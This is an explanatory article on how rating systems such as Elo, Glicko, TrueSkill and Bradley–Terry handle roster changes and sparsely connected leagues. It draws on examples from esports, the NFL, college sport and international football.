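Another approach is to judge players by role, as PandaSkill does in League of Legends with a separate model for each role. Xu and Moka let the influence of Rating 2.0 vary between players so that the model wouldn't automatically mark down a team's leader. However, their prior for each player's multiplier is centred on zero, so a good score is as likely to count against a player as for them until the results show otherwise.

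*Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus Models for Evaluating and Scouting Football (Soccer) Players* (Bajons and Hornik, 2024) gives each footballer two ratings, one for taking part in a possession and one for being on the pitch. The participation rating can separate two centre-backs who play every minute together, because they touch the ball in different possessions. The on-pitch rating can credit a forward who draws defenders away without touching the ball. The penalties tested in the paper include one that groups players by position, so that analysts can compare defenders with defenders.

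The method needs a lot of data. Bajons and Hornik used 53,233 possessions from one Spanish league season, of which about 690 (1.3%) ended in a goal. With so few goals for estimating 1,112 ratings, the penalty still strongly influences how the model divides the credit.

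## Should the team or its players be rated when the roster changes?

A forecaster who can't separate teammates' individual skills can rate the team as a unit. This works well while the same players stay together, because every match gives evidence about the line-up being forecast, including its teamwork. When a player leaves, the rating describes a line-up that no longer exists. The forecaster can then add up the current players' ratings, or use ratings for the pairs and trios that are still together.

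### A worked example

Suppose A, B, C, D and E have only ever played together, and their team has an Elo rating of 1650, 150 points above the league average. A, B, C and D are really worth 15 points more than an average player each, and E is worth 60 more. The other 30 points come from teamwork, at 3 points for each of the ten pairs. F, an average player, now replaces E. Only the six pairs among A, B, C and D remain, so the new line-up is worth 4 × 15 + 6 × 3 = 78 points above average. Its true chance of beating an average team is 0.61.

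The results reveal only the total of 150. Keeping the old team rating gives a forecast of 0.70. A system that rates players has to split the 150 points equally, at 30 each, so the four who stay contribute 120 and the forecast is 0.67. A system that rates pairs needs a formula for turning pair ratings into a team rating. For groups of k players in a team of K, one choice is

team rating = (K/k) × average rating of the team's k-player groups

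Before the change, each pair is rated 60 points above average, since 5/2 × 60 = 150. Afterwards, six pairs still have 60 and the four new ones start at 0. The average of all ten is 36, so the team's rating is 5/2 × 36 = 90 points and the forecast is 0.63.

If D had left instead of E, every system would have made the same forecast, but the true strength would have been 123 points and the true chance 0.67. The last two columns show how much each forecast's error adds to the expected log loss.

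| What the system rates | Groups that survive | Forecast | Added loss if E left | Added loss if D left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team, keeping its old rating | – | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Players | 4 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Pairs | 6 of 10 | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Trios | 4 of 10 | 0.59 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Groups of four | 1 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Exact line-ups, starting afresh | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.059 |

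Rating pairs of players works best when the star leaves, but only because it removes 40% of the team's lead whichever player leaves. If each of the five players is equally likely to leave, adding up individual player ratings works best, with an average added loss of 0.001, compared with 0.003 for pair ratings and 0.006 for keeping the old team rating.

This comparison favours player ratings because it assumes F's rating is correct. In practice F also comes from a team, and F's rating may be an equal share of that team's success. The same error made the forecast for A's transfer so uncertain in the TrueSkill example.

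Another option is to keep the team rating but increase its uncertainty. Suppose players' contributions have a standard deviation of 40 points. Replacing one player then typically changes the team's strength by about 57 points. Combining this with a Glicko rating deviation of 50 raises the deviation to 76, and the effective K for the next match rises from about 14 to about 31. The first forecast is more cautious but no more accurate on average, and match results then correct the rating about twice as fast.

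### TeamSkill

In *Team chemistry*, DeLong (2013) tested group ratings on Halo 3, a shooting game that professional teams of four played in the Major League Gaming circuit. The data covered 566 players and 186 teams in more than 9,100 games from 2008 and 2009, some from tournaments and others from online practice. Teams often replaced one or two players after a poor tournament, so the data contain many partly new line-ups.

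A team of four contains 15 groups: four single players, six pairs, four trios and the full line-up. DeLong's method, TeamSkill, gives every group its own rating and updates it after each game using Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill. DeLong first forecast games from one group size at a time, with the formula above, and then tried several ways of combining the sizes. One of the best, AllK-EV, averages the team ratings from every size for which the team has some history. DeLong measured accuracy just before each of ten tournaments. These are the overall figures for tournament games:

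| Underlying system | Players | Pairs | Trios | Full line-ups | All sizes (AllK-EV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 63.9% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Glicko | 63.8% | 63.7% | 61.6% | 58.8% | 64.7% |
| TrueSkill | 64.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | 57.6% | 63.6% |

Accuracy fell as the groups got larger. A larger group's rating reflects more of its members' teamwork, but it is based on fewer games, and every roster change creates new groups with no history. DeLong calls the period before the new groups' ratings become reliable "burn in". Larger groups also have fewer opponents in common, which makes their ratings harder to compare.

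Results from scrimmages support this explanation. Ratings of full line-ups predicted correctly 63.1% of the time with Elo, 63.7% with Glicko and 63.2% with TrueSkill, compared with 64.3%, 63.1% and 63.6% for player ratings. The gap of 5 to 7 percentage points nearly disappeared, probably because teams practised often enough for each line-up to build its own record.

In TeamSkill, a full line-up starts from a default rating after any change. DeLong did not test a team rating that carries over when one player leaves, which is how most team ratings work. The poor results for full line-ups therefore show that discarding a team's record hurts forecasts, but they provide little evidence about the effect of keeping a slightly outdated record.

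AllK-EV, which combines all the group sizes, gave small and uneven gains over player ratings. With Glicko, it improved on them by 0.9 percentage points in tournament games, 0.6 in scrimmages and 0.4 in both together. With TrueSkill, it was better in two of the three comparisons, and with Elo in none. DeLong attributes the Elo result to the fact that Elo doesn't track how uncertain a rating is, so new groups with little history dilute the team's rating.

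The gains were larger in close games, which DeLong selected as in the Halo 2 test of TrueSkill. With Glicko on tournament games, AllK-EV correctly predicted 57.0% of the games that were close according to player ratings, while player ratings correctly predicted 48.4% of the games that were close according to AllK-EV (p = 0.017). The gain was much smaller with TrueSkill, at 51.0% against 50.0%, and there was none with Elo. Group ratings can apparently help predict some games that look even from the players' ratings, but the two methods were not forecasting the same games.

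DeLong also tried letting the weights of the different group sizes change with their recent accuracy, but this gave no clear benefit over equal weights. Adding statistics such as kills per death when AllK-EV's forecast was between 47% and 53% raised Glicko's tournament accuracy from 64.7% to 65.7%, while using them for every game lowered it to 56.6%. DeLong chose the 47–53% range because it gave the highest accuracy on the same Halo data, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

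Some pairs and trios ended with ratings far above the sum of their members' ratings. DeLong attributes the excess to team chemistry, the extra strength players have together beyond their individual skill. But a pair also gains points when its other two teammates are excellent, and its members' own ratings include games played in weaker teams. The excess may therefore reflect the strength of their teammates as much as how well the two played together.

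### From Halo to basketball

DeLong repeated the test on 883 games from the 2011–12 National Basketball Association season. Substitutions divided each game into about 29 stretches in which the same ten players were on court, and the task was to forecast which side would outscore the other in each one. An average stretch lasted only 101 seconds, so luck mostly decided the result. Over the 19,483 stretches of at least 30 seconds, the best method based on player ratings was right 51.98% of the time and the best group method 52.18%.

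The group methods' lead grew from 2.0 percentage points for stretches of at least 300 seconds to 6.0 for those of at least 450 seconds, and DeLong concluded that chemistry matters more the longer a line-up stays on court. The evidence is weak, since only 252 stretches lasted 450 seconds and none of the differences over all games was significant at the 5% level.

DeLong also exaggerates the trend by comparing the best of three player-based methods with the best of 36 group-based ones, some of which had several settings. With 252 stretches, chance alone moves a method's accuracy by about three points, so the best of many methods will look good even if none has a real advantage. This effect grows as the number of stretches shrinks, which matches the pattern DeLong found. The winning method reached 57.5% with its best settings but averaged 54.7% across all those tried.

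Other basketball research has been limited by the number of possible groups. A squad of 15 contains 105 pairs, 455 trios and 3,003 line-ups of five, most of which play together rarely or never. Josephs and Upton added a term for each pair to a ridge regression, but considered the approach unworkable for larger groups. Their main alternative uses the scoring margins of pairs, trios and larger groups as extra data, but still estimates only one number per player.

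That alternative can't capture chemistry, because its value for a pair is just the sum of the two players' values. In the 2021–22 season, it valued the Philadelphia 76ers' Joel Embiid at 14.1, James Harden at 8.9, and the two as a pair at 22.9, which differs from the sum of 23.0 only because of rounding. Harden joined the team midway through that season and played 793 minutes, and the method did place him sensibly, second in the team to Embiid.

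A second method from the same paper gives each group its own value and pulls the values of groups with shared members towards each other. The strength of the pull is the number of shared players divided by the number of distinct players across the two groups. Two line-ups of five that share four players have a strength of 4/6, and two that share three have 3/7. This suits roster changes, because a new line-up's value is pulled more strongly towards the old one's when more players have stayed. Josephs and Upton compared their ratings with established player statistics rather than testing forecasts, so it is unknown how well the method forecasts.

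### Sum, best or worst member

A system that rates players needs a rule for combining their ratings into a team rating, and the rule determines how much a replacement matters. If the rule adds the ratings, replacing any player with someone rated differently changes the forecast. If it uses only the best player's rating, replacing anyone else has no effect unless the newcomer is better than that player. If it uses only the worst player's rating, replacing the best player has no effect unless the newcomer becomes the worst.

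Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games*, compared the three rules under Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill. They used 25,000 matches between teams of two in PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, 52,000 matches of League of Legends and 26,000 of Counter-Strike, both with teams of five. In the first game, where many teams compete at once, they scored how well the forecast order matched the real one. In the other two they measured accuracy. These are the results for Elo ratings over all players:

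| Game | Sum | Best member | Worst member |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (order score) | 60.2% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| League of Legends (accuracy) | 49.2% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| Counter-Strike (accuracy) | 64.7% | 64.3% | 60.8% |

Dehpanah and colleagues conclude that a team's best player mostly determines its performance, but the data support a narrower conclusion. In League of Legends, every rule for combining player ratings was about as accurate as a coin toss, because the ratings were based on very few results. The 324,000 players filled 520,000 places in the matches, an average of 1.6 matches each. In the Battlegrounds data, ranking teams by their members' previous finishing positions scored 60.8%, better than Elo with summed player ratings.

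The Counter-Strike players averaged about 53 matches each. Rating a team by the sum of its players' ratings was slightly more accurate than using its best member's rating with Elo, 1.6 points more accurate with TrueSkill, and equally accurate with Glicko. Using the worst member's rating was clearly the poorest choice with all three. Counter-Strike is also the only one of the three datasets in which ratings forecast head-to-head matches usefully, so its results, which favour the sum, are the best evidence for forecasting professional teams.

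The best-member rule looked strongest for the top 1,000 players, with 76% accuracy in League of Legends using Elo, against 61% for the sum. But Dehpanah and colleagues picked these players by their latest ratings and then scored forecasts of their first ten games. Players with the highest final ratings are mostly those who won, so a rule that makes them favourites looks accurate even if they won by luck. The same selection explains why the worst-member rule with TrueSkill was right only 26% of the time, much worse than guessing.

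### Between seasons and between quarterbacks

American football teams change many players every summer and then play few matches, so forecasters can't wait for results to correct the ratings. The simplest approach ignores the players. According to *NFL Elo Ratings Are Back!* (Paine, 2015), the Elo ratings that FiveThirtyEight published for the National Football League (NFL) used only final scores and match locations. Forecasters who use such ratings commonly move each team's rating part of the way back to the league average before a new season.

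How far a team's rating should be pulled toward the league average between seasons depends on how much of its lead was luck and how much of its real strength has changed. Suppose true strengths in a league have a standard deviation of 100 points and ratings have a chance error of 42, as at K = 20. Luck then accounts for about 15% of the variance in the ratings, so on average only 85% of a team's lead is real. If a quarter of the real lead disappears over the summer as players leave, the best forecast keeps 0.85 × 0.75, or 64%, of the lead. With a league average of 1500, a team rated 1650 would start the next season at about 1596.

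This pull is right on average, but it is the same for a team that kept all its players and a team that lost its best ones. Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work* describes a more detailed system for the NFL. At the start of each season, the system combines last season's team rating with a roster rating, which adds up every player's value as projected from the past three seasons, age and, for younger players, draft position. The sum has limits, since a second good quarterback adds little when only one plays at a time.

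Team and player ratings can also be combined during a season. Silver Bulletin estimates that quarterbacks provide about 30% of the value that players add, and that changing the quarterback can shift the scoring margin by a touchdown or more in extreme cases. It equates one point of scoring margin with about 21.5 Elo points, so a seven-point drop is about 150 Elo points and lowers an even team's chance of winning to 0.30. Losing an outstanding player at another position usually lowers the margin by half a point to one point, which reduces the same chance only to 0.48 or 0.47.

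The quarterback adjustment has to avoid counting the same player twice, since the team's recent results already include the old quarterback's performances. Silver Bulletin therefore compares the expected starter with the average quality of the team's quarterback play in recent games. If that average was worth 4 points a game and the new starter is worth 1, the adjustment is −3 points, even though the new starter is better than the league average. As the new starter plays more games, the team's recent average falls towards 1 and the adjustment shrinks, while the team rating comes to reflect the change.

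A personal forecasting site by iggysiegel starts from a model by Glickman and Stern, which lets team strengths drift from week to week and allows for roster turnover between seasons. The model's main weakness, according to the site, is that it doesn't react immediately when a quarterback such as Patrick Mahomes is injured, so the site adds a separate term for quarterbacks.

TeamRankings reports in *NFL Preseason Rankings Methodology* that building preseason ratings with a separate model significantly improved its forecasts during the season, and that giving those ratings some weight helped even in the final weeks. Paine (2024), in *2024 NFL Elo Ratings and Projections*, likewise planned to blend a preseason estimate with results as they came in. Preseason ratings are closer together than end-of-season ratings because a forecaster with little evidence about a new roster should keep each team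 near the average.

### Who keeps the points in Counter-Strike

Professional Counter-Strike teams have five players and change them often, so their rankings need a rule for when a team becomes a new team. Valve, the game's publisher, ranks groups of players rather than clubs. According to csdb.gg's *Counter-Strike Team Rankings Explained*, a line-up keeps its record as long as at least three of its five players remain. For example, VSGG's *Heroic will not lose the VRS point* (2025) reports that the club Heroic replaced one player and kept its whole score in Valve's standings. The news site HLTV also requires three players to remain for a team to keep its points.

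A rule like this is simple and hard to dispute, but its forecasts are crude. In the worked example, with average replacements and opponents, the forecast is too high after the first two departures and too low after the third. It stays at 0.70 when E and then D leave, while the true chance falls to 0.61 and then 0.58. If C then goes too, the record disappears and a system that restarts the team at the average gives 0.50, although the true chance is still 0.55 because A and B remain.

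The tournament organiser ESL instead rated each team by adding up its players' points. It found that signing a better player often lowered a team's ranking, because the newcomer had fewer points than the player who left. After major roster changes, ESL also capped the team's new total at its old points, so a rebuilt team could not rise immediately. ESL announced a mixed model for March 2024 that would let a team make one change every 120 days without losing points. In another post, ESL said technical problems were delaying this model, and ESL (2025) then replaced references to its own ranking in its rulebook with Valve's standings.

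An older ranking by the players' association CSPPA used a different compromise. According to bsalerno's *csgo ratings philosophy*, players kept all their points if the whole roster moved to another club, but lost half of them if they joined a new team. In effect, half of a player's record was credited to former teammates. The half is a rough guess, but it allows for uncertainty about how much each teammate contributed, which a plain sum of player points does not.

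Valve changed its roster rule after the team Complexity played an event in Austin without its regular player Håkon "hallzerk" Fjærli. Dust2.us' *Valve adds new roster participating requirements to VRS* reports that players now count as part of the main roster only if they have played in at least five of the team's previous ten matches. The change protects the team's record when a stand-in plays only briefly. A forecaster still has to allow for the stand-in in those matches, because the rating describes the regular five.

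### How much do roster changes hurt forecasts?

Few direct measurements exist of how well ratings forecast games soon after a roster change. DeLong's accuracy figures and those of Dehpanah and colleagues combine these games with all the others, and *EsportsBench* had no information about who played. Valve tested its standings as a forecasting tool by calculating a win probability for each match from the previous week's standings and checking the calibration in bands of five percentage points, according to its *counter-strike_regional_standings* (2024).

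Forecast and observed win rates had a rank correlation of 0.98, so teams with higher forecasts won more often. But rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, and in this early version of the model, weak teams won more often than forecast and strong teams less often. Outdated records of teams whose rosters had changed could explain some of this overconfidence, but so could ratings that partly reflect luck, and a test of all matches together can't separate the two.

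A better test would record how many of a team's players had changed in its last ten matches, then compare the log loss of a team rating and a sum of player ratings for each number of changes. This test needs a lot of data. In the worked example, where each of the five players is equally likely to leave, the sum's expected lead in log loss over the old team rating is 0.0046 per match, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for a single match. The expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 1,250 matches played soon after a single replacement. Professional video games probably produce that many in a few years, but an NFL season has only 272 regular-season games, and few of them follow a change as clear as a new quarterback.

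## What goes wrong when groups of competitors rarely meet?

Elo can compare two competitors who have never met if other matches connect them, for example if both have played the same opponent. When few or no matches connect two groups, comparisons between their members depend mostly on each group's starting ratings.

A rating pool is a group of competitors who play mostly one another, such as the clubs in a national league. Adding 200 points to every rating in a pool changes no forecast for matches inside it, so the results of those matches can't show how strong the pool is relative to any other. Similarly, the results of teammates who always play together show their total strength but not each player's share of it.

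Suppose two leagues, North and South, have ten teams each, and every team started on 1500. Matches within a league only move points between its own teams, so each league still averages 1500, even though North is truly 200 points stronger. Both champions are rated 1600, so Elo forecasts an even match between them, but North's champion has a 76% chance of winning. The error adds 0.142 to the expected log loss of that match, about 18 times the average gap between Elo and Glicko-2 in *EsportsBench*.

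An ordinary calibration check can miss this error. Suppose the higher-rated team in a cross-league match leads by 70 points, so its forecast chance of winning is 0.60. Its true chance is 0.83 if it comes from North and 0.32 if it comes from South. If half of these favourites come from each league, they win about 57% of their matches, which is close to the forecast. The error becomes visible only when the analyst separates the results by the favourite's league.

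### How slowly Elo closes the gap

Suppose a North team plays a South team with the same rating, at K = 20. The North team scores 0.76 on average but Elo expects 0.50, so on average it gains 5.2 points and its opponent loses 5.2. Each league has ten teams, so North's average rating rises by about half a point and South's falls by the same amount. One match between the leagues therefore widens the gap between their averages by only about one point, and the gap needs to widen by 200.

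Each correction gets smaller as the rating gap between the groups approaches its true size. If domestic matches spread the points evenly within each group before the next linking match, halving the error takes about 140 linking matches on average, or 14 years at ten a year.

The same few teams usually play most of the matches between leagues, which can make the correction look faster than it is. If the two champions play each other five times, North's champion gains about 23 points on average and South's loses 23, so the forecast for North's champion in a sixth match rises from 0.50 to 0.57. But North's champion is now overrated relative to the rest of its league. Over the following season it loses most of those points to domestic rivals, and South's champion regains most of the points it lost. Once the points have spread through both leagues, the league averages differ by less than 5 points,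 and the forecast for two teams from different leagues that started with equal ratings is 0.51.

A larger K for international matches speeds this up, but it also lets a few lucky wins distort the champion's rating at home.

### When results can determine the gap

In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which the Bradley–Terry model has a unique best fit, apart from the arbitrary constant. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the estimates exist unless the teams can be divided into groups A and B so that A's teams won every match between the groups. In a network with an arrow from the winner of each match to the loser, this means there must be a path along the arrows from every team to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls such a network strongly connected.

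The condition can fail in two ways. If the groups never play each other, any gap between them fits the results equally well, and as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, more data from inside the groups will not help. If the groups play but one group wins every match between them, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes those results more probable. The second failure is common when linking matches are scarce. North would win all of three linking matches between equally rated teams 44% of the time, and all ten of ten 6% of the time.

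*Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model* (2011) studies schedules with many games inside divisions and few between them. It shows when Ford's condition, which guarantees finite rating estimates, almost certainly holds for a large number of competitors. Those estimates may still be poor, and their precision depends on the number of matches between divisions.

Suppose we know the differences inside each league exactly, and each linking match pairs teams of equal true strength. Each match then contributes 0.25/s² of information about the gap, where s is 173.7 as before. After n matches the standard error of the estimated gap is

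2s/√n = 347/√n

Ten linking matches estimate the gap between the leagues with a standard error of about 110 points, and a hundred with about 35. If North's teams are 200 points stronger than the opponents they meet, the standard errors rise to about 129 and 41 because each result is more predictable. Ten matches therefore can't reliably distinguish a gap of 200 points from no gap at all. A hundred can, but after those hundred matches Elo at K = 20 would, on average, put the league averages only about 79 points apart.

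Glicko and TrueSkill don't solve this problem, even though they track the uncertainty in each rating. Each domestic match shrinks a team's sigma because the calculation treats the opponent's level as partly known, but domestic matches give no information about the level of the league as a whole. A team that has played 500 matches, all domestic, can have a very small sigma, and the forecast for its first international match will be far too confident.

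### How well connected is the schedule?

Ford's condition only determines whether a schedule can work. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, measure how well a schedule connects the competitors and show how this affects Elo's learning speed.

They give each pair of competitors a weight, which is the probability that the next match is between those two. From the weights they build a matrix. The diagonal entry for each competitor is the sum of its weights, and the other entries are minus the weight of each pair. The matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ, is its spectral gap. It is zero if some group never plays the rest, and close to zero if only a few matches connect the groups. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that Elo ratings, averaged over many matches, come close to the true strengths after a number of matches proportional to

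log n / (ηλ)

where n is the number of competitors and η is K/173.7. Halving λ doubles the number of matches needed. The proof assumes constant strengths and limits how far ratings can spread.

Suppose 3% of all matches are between the North and South leagues, spread evenly over the teams. The eigenvalue is 0.006 for the gap between the leagues and about 0.111 for differences inside a league, so Elo corrects small errors in the gap about 18 times more slowly. At K = 20, it halves a small error inside a league after about 220 matches in total, or 22 per team. Halving a small error between the leagues takes about 4,000 matches, or 400 per team. A forecaster who looks only at domestic matches would think the ratings had settled long before then.

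Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti also simulated two groups of 20 players whose average strengths differed by 174 Elo points. In one version a single pair of players linked the groups, and in the other each player had one opponent in the other group. The ratings approached the true strengths slowly when matches were drawn evenly from all the permitted pairs, and far faster under a schedule designed to maximize λ, which played the linking pairs much more often. In theory, n players split into two equal groups with k linking pairs need roughly n³/k matches under the even schedule and roughly n under the best one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

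Few leagues could adopt the best schedule. When only one pair links the groups, those two players have to meet repeatedly, and Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti acknowledge that some competitors may have to play an overwhelming number of matches. More practically, if ratings are meant to compare leagues, an extra international match helps much more than an extra domestic one.

#### American college sport

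College teams in the United States play some games within their conference, a group of colleges with a shared schedule, and some outside it. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) compares nine sports in the top division using approximate figures for 2025–26. Feldman warns that conferences that rarely play each other become "relatively isolated clusters". The last column below estimates the number of games outside the conference by multiplying the midpoints of Feldman's ranges.

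| Sport | Teams | Games per team | Share outside the conference | Games outside, per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 136 | 12–13 | 40% | 5 |
| Men's basketball | 365 | 31–32 | 35–55% | 14 |
| Softball | 308 | 50–60 | 50–70% | 33 |
| Men's lacrosse | 77 | 15–16 | 50% | 8 |
| Men's ice hockey | 63 | 35–40 | 30% | 11 |
| Women's ice hockey | 45 | 35–45 | 25% | 10 |

Women's hockey has the smallest share of cross-conference games, but each team plays about twice as many as a football team. Hockey also has far fewer teams, so those games cover more of the possible pairings. Feldman therefore rates hockey's head-to-head connections as medium and those of the other seven sports as low. The share of cross-conference games is a poor guide on its own to how well conferences are connected, so a forecaster should also count the games.

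Suppose football had 11 conferences of 12 teams, and each team played five games outside its own conference. Any two conferences would play each other about six times. Those six games alone would estimate the gap between the two conferences with a standard error of about 142 Elo points, even if every game were between equal teams. Including games against the other nine conferences lowers the standard error to about 60 points. The indirect comparisons therefore add more information than the direct games, but a 60-point error would still move a forecast from 0.50 to 0.59.

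Part of Feldman's remedy is to use scoring margins, which contain more information per game than wins and losses and so matter most when data are sparse. Feldman also recommends validating a formula separately for each sport rather than assuming that one suits them all, as the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) does for team sports in its second and third divisions. Feldman didn't test any ranking method's forecasts, so the comparison shows where problems are likely but not how large they are.

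### Rating the league as well as the team

A rating system can estimate a level shared by every team in a league. One international result then provides evidence about the whole league. Without a shared level, the result would directly change only the ratings of the teams that played, and would affect the rest of the league only through later domestic matches.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin rate football clubs in 252 leagues, starting each club at a rating estimated for its league from results instead of at a worldwide average. International matches are less than 3% of their data, so when estimating the settings they give a match in a continental competition four times the weight of a domestic match, and one at the FIFA Club World Cup ten times. Without the extra weight, the errors from consistently overrating a league's clubs in international matches would hardly affect the total loss.

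They estimated the settings on seasons before 2021 and tested the forecasts on later ones. Their log loss averages three yes-or-no losses, for a home win, a draw and an away win, so it isn't comparable with the figures for other sports. On this scale, a forecast that gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.637.

| Test matches | Number | Elo | Modified Glicko | Modified Glicko without league levels |
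|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 301,671 | 0.591 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| International | 9,481 | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.599 |

Removing the league levels worsened the forecast score by 0.0005 in domestic matches and by 0.044 in international ones, where it eliminated the whole advantage over Elo. Across all matches, the score worsened by only 0.0018, which is small enough to overlook. These results are strong because the test is large and the forecasts used only earlier matches.

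Shelopugin and Sirotkin also checked each league's level by comparing its clubs' actual and expected scores in international test matches. Across the 142 leagues with at least 20 such matches, the average difference was 0.042 per match, and luck alone would give about 0.040. Some leagues differed by more. Saudi clubs scored 0.051 above expectation after their league began signing star players in 2023, and Ukrainian clubs scored 0.082 below it after many players left the country in 2022. A league's level can change within months, but the change shows only in international matches. Japanese clubs scored 0.111 above expectation over 181 matches, more than three times the difference expected from luck, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin have no explanation yet.

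Some leagues have too few links to other leagues for any estimate of their strength. Shelopugin and Sirotkin leave six isolated leagues out of their published table, including the first divisions of Bermuda and Yemen, because their clubs had played no matches against other leagues in three seasons and no promotion or relegation connected them to other leagues. They also leave out the Russian leagues, whose clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022. For countries with fewer than 30 international matches, they cap a new league's starting rating at 1400, below the world average of 1500, reasoning that leagues with little international history tend to be weak. The cap is a sensible prior belief to use when results are missing, but it would underrate a strong isolated league until its clubs played abroad.

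A single rating for a whole league can also be misleading. Using a weighted average of each league's eight best clubs, Shelopugin and Sirotkin rate the Saudi league slightly above the Brazilian one, at 2093 against 2067. But the median Brazilian club is rated 120 points higher than the median Saudi club. International matches mostly involve the best clubs, so they provide little evidence of how much weaker the rest of a league is.

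#### Riot's 80/20 blend

Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, faces the same problem with its professional teams, because they play nearly all their matches inside regional leagues. Riot Games (2024) introduced a ranking that gives every league an Elo rating of its own and combines it with the team's:

Power Score = 0.8 × team Elo + 0.2 × league Elo

League ratings depend on international results. According to LoL Esports (2024), the league rating uses three years of results because international games are scarce, while the team rating uses two because older results matter less for teams that have changed players. K depends on the stage of the event, from 8 to 20 in regional play and up to 36 in international playoffs.

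Because of the 20% weight, league ratings must differ widely to represent real differences. If team ratings captured none of the 200-point gap between North and South, the league ratings would have to differ by 1,000 points. Riot's league ratings did differ widely in the 2024 edition of Riot Games' *Global Power Rankings*, where South Korea's league had 1,873 points and Latin America's had 583. A fifth of that difference is 258 points, so on the usual 400-point scale a Korean team would have a 0.82 chance against a Latin American team with the same team Elo.

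The league ratings can also change quickly. Sheep Esports (2026) listed South Korea's league at 1,586 points and Europe's at 1,169 on 9 March 2026, before the international tournament First Stand. A second Sheep Esports report (2026) listed them at 1,425 and 1,297 two weeks later. The gap fell from 417 points to 128, which lowers a Korean team's predicted chance of beating a European team with the same team Elo from 0.62 to 0.54. During the tournament, the European team G2 beat Gen.G, the Korean favourite, 3–0.

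The gap shrank by 58 points in Power Score terms. Even 30 evenly matched games between two regions would leave a standard error of about 63 points, and these two played far fewer at a single short tournament. So the change may have corrected an old error, or it may have been luck. Riot's method responds to new international evidence much faster than plain Elo, but its ratings are noisier.

Riot reports 65% accuracy for the blend and concludes that expected results closely match actual ones. Accuracy can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't measure how well the stated probabilities match the results. Most of the matches are also presumably regional, where the league rating cancels out. Log loss on international matches alone would test the league ratings properly. Riot has since added kills and gold to the team component and adopted the same 80/20 blend for its shooting game Valorant,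 according to Sheep Esports' *VALORANT*.

#### PandaSkill

PandaSkill rates individual League of Legends players and also rates each region. Its developers work for PandaScore, an esports data company, so they have a commercial interest in good ratings. Only 904 (2.4%) of the 37,388 professional games they used came from the two global tournaments, the Mid-Season Invitational and the World Championship.

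PandaSkill first uses a separate machine-learning model for each of the five roles to turn a player's statistics from a game into a performance score, so that players who protect teammates, for example, are compared with others in the same role. The rating library OpenSkill then treats the game as a free-for-all among the ten players, ranked by performance score instead of by which team won. Finally, PandaSkill combines each player's rating within their region with a rating for the region itself.

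Adding the region rating raised accuracy in games between regions from 67.4% to 69.2%. If all 904 games counted, that is about 16 more correct forecasts. How easily luck could produce this gain depends on how often the two versions chose different winners. If they disagreed on 100 games, the new version would have been right in 58 of them, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The gain is in the expected direction and agrees with the football results, but it is weak evidence on its own.

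Ranking players by their performance scores instead of the match result slightly lowered overall accuracy. This makes sense because past results directly measure an unchanged team's combined strength.

Individual statistics also don't show how strong one region is relative to another. A player who gets many kills against weak regional opponents can have the same statistics as a better player who faces strong ones. Region ratings therefore still have to come from the few games between regions. If a region's rating is wrong, forecasts of its games against other regions will tend to err in the same direction. Calibration therefore matters as much as accuracy, and analysts should check it separately for each region, as Shelopugin and Sirotkin did for football leagues.

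### Confederations and federations

National football teams play most of their matches inside six continental confederations, and the World Cup provides most of the links between them. From 2006 until 2018, FIFA dealt with this by including a fixed weight for the confederations involved in its ranking formula, which multiplied that weight by points for the result, the importance of the match and the rank of the opponent. *Ranking structures and Rank-Rank Correlations of Countries* (2014) gives the weights as 1.0 for Europe and South America, 0.88 for North and Central America, 0.86 for Asia and Africa, and 0.85 for Oceania.

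Under those rules, a win in a World Cup qualifier against a team ranked 50th earned 3 × 2.5 × 150 = 1,125 points if both teams were European, and 968 if both were Asian. *Dynamic Network 3 -- 0 FIFA Rankings* (2018) objects that the formula counted strength twice, through the opponent's rank and through the confederation. The confederation weights also stayed fixed however the teams performed against each other, whereas Riot's league ratings change with results.

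The Elo formula that FIFA adopted in 2018 has no confederation weight. That removed the double counting, but now only matches between confederations can correct their relative levels. A World Cup group match has a K of 50, so a team that beats an equally rated team from another confederation gains 25 points. If the winner's confederation has 50 members, its average rating rises by half a point.

FIFA's special rules add another distortion. Teams can't lose points in the knockout rounds of a final tournament, so these matches can add points to the total. *FIFA ranking* (2022) counted 124 matches between June 2018 and October 2021 in which this rule or the penalty shoot-out rule applied. These matches added 1,739 points, about 14 each. Later matches pass some of these points from the knockout teams to others in their confederations.

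*The allocation of FIFA World Cup slots* (2023) extends FIFA's method to rate the confederations themselves, using World Cup matches and intercontinental play-offs, to decide how many places each should have. It notes that the knockout rule could in theory create a "vicious" circle. A confederation with more places has more teams in the knockout rounds, where its rating can't fall, and the higher rating would then justify keeping the places.

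Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate a starting level for each confederation from past results. South American teams start 415 points above European ones, while African teams start 295 points below European ones, Asian teams 653, North and Central American teams 700 and Oceanian teams 1,153. These levels describe where teams enter the system, not how strong the confederations are today. On 592 matches at World Cups and continental championships since 2021, their model's log loss was 0.545, against 0.582 for an Elo system that started every team equal. Without the confederation levels, their model's loss in these tournaments rose by 0.028.

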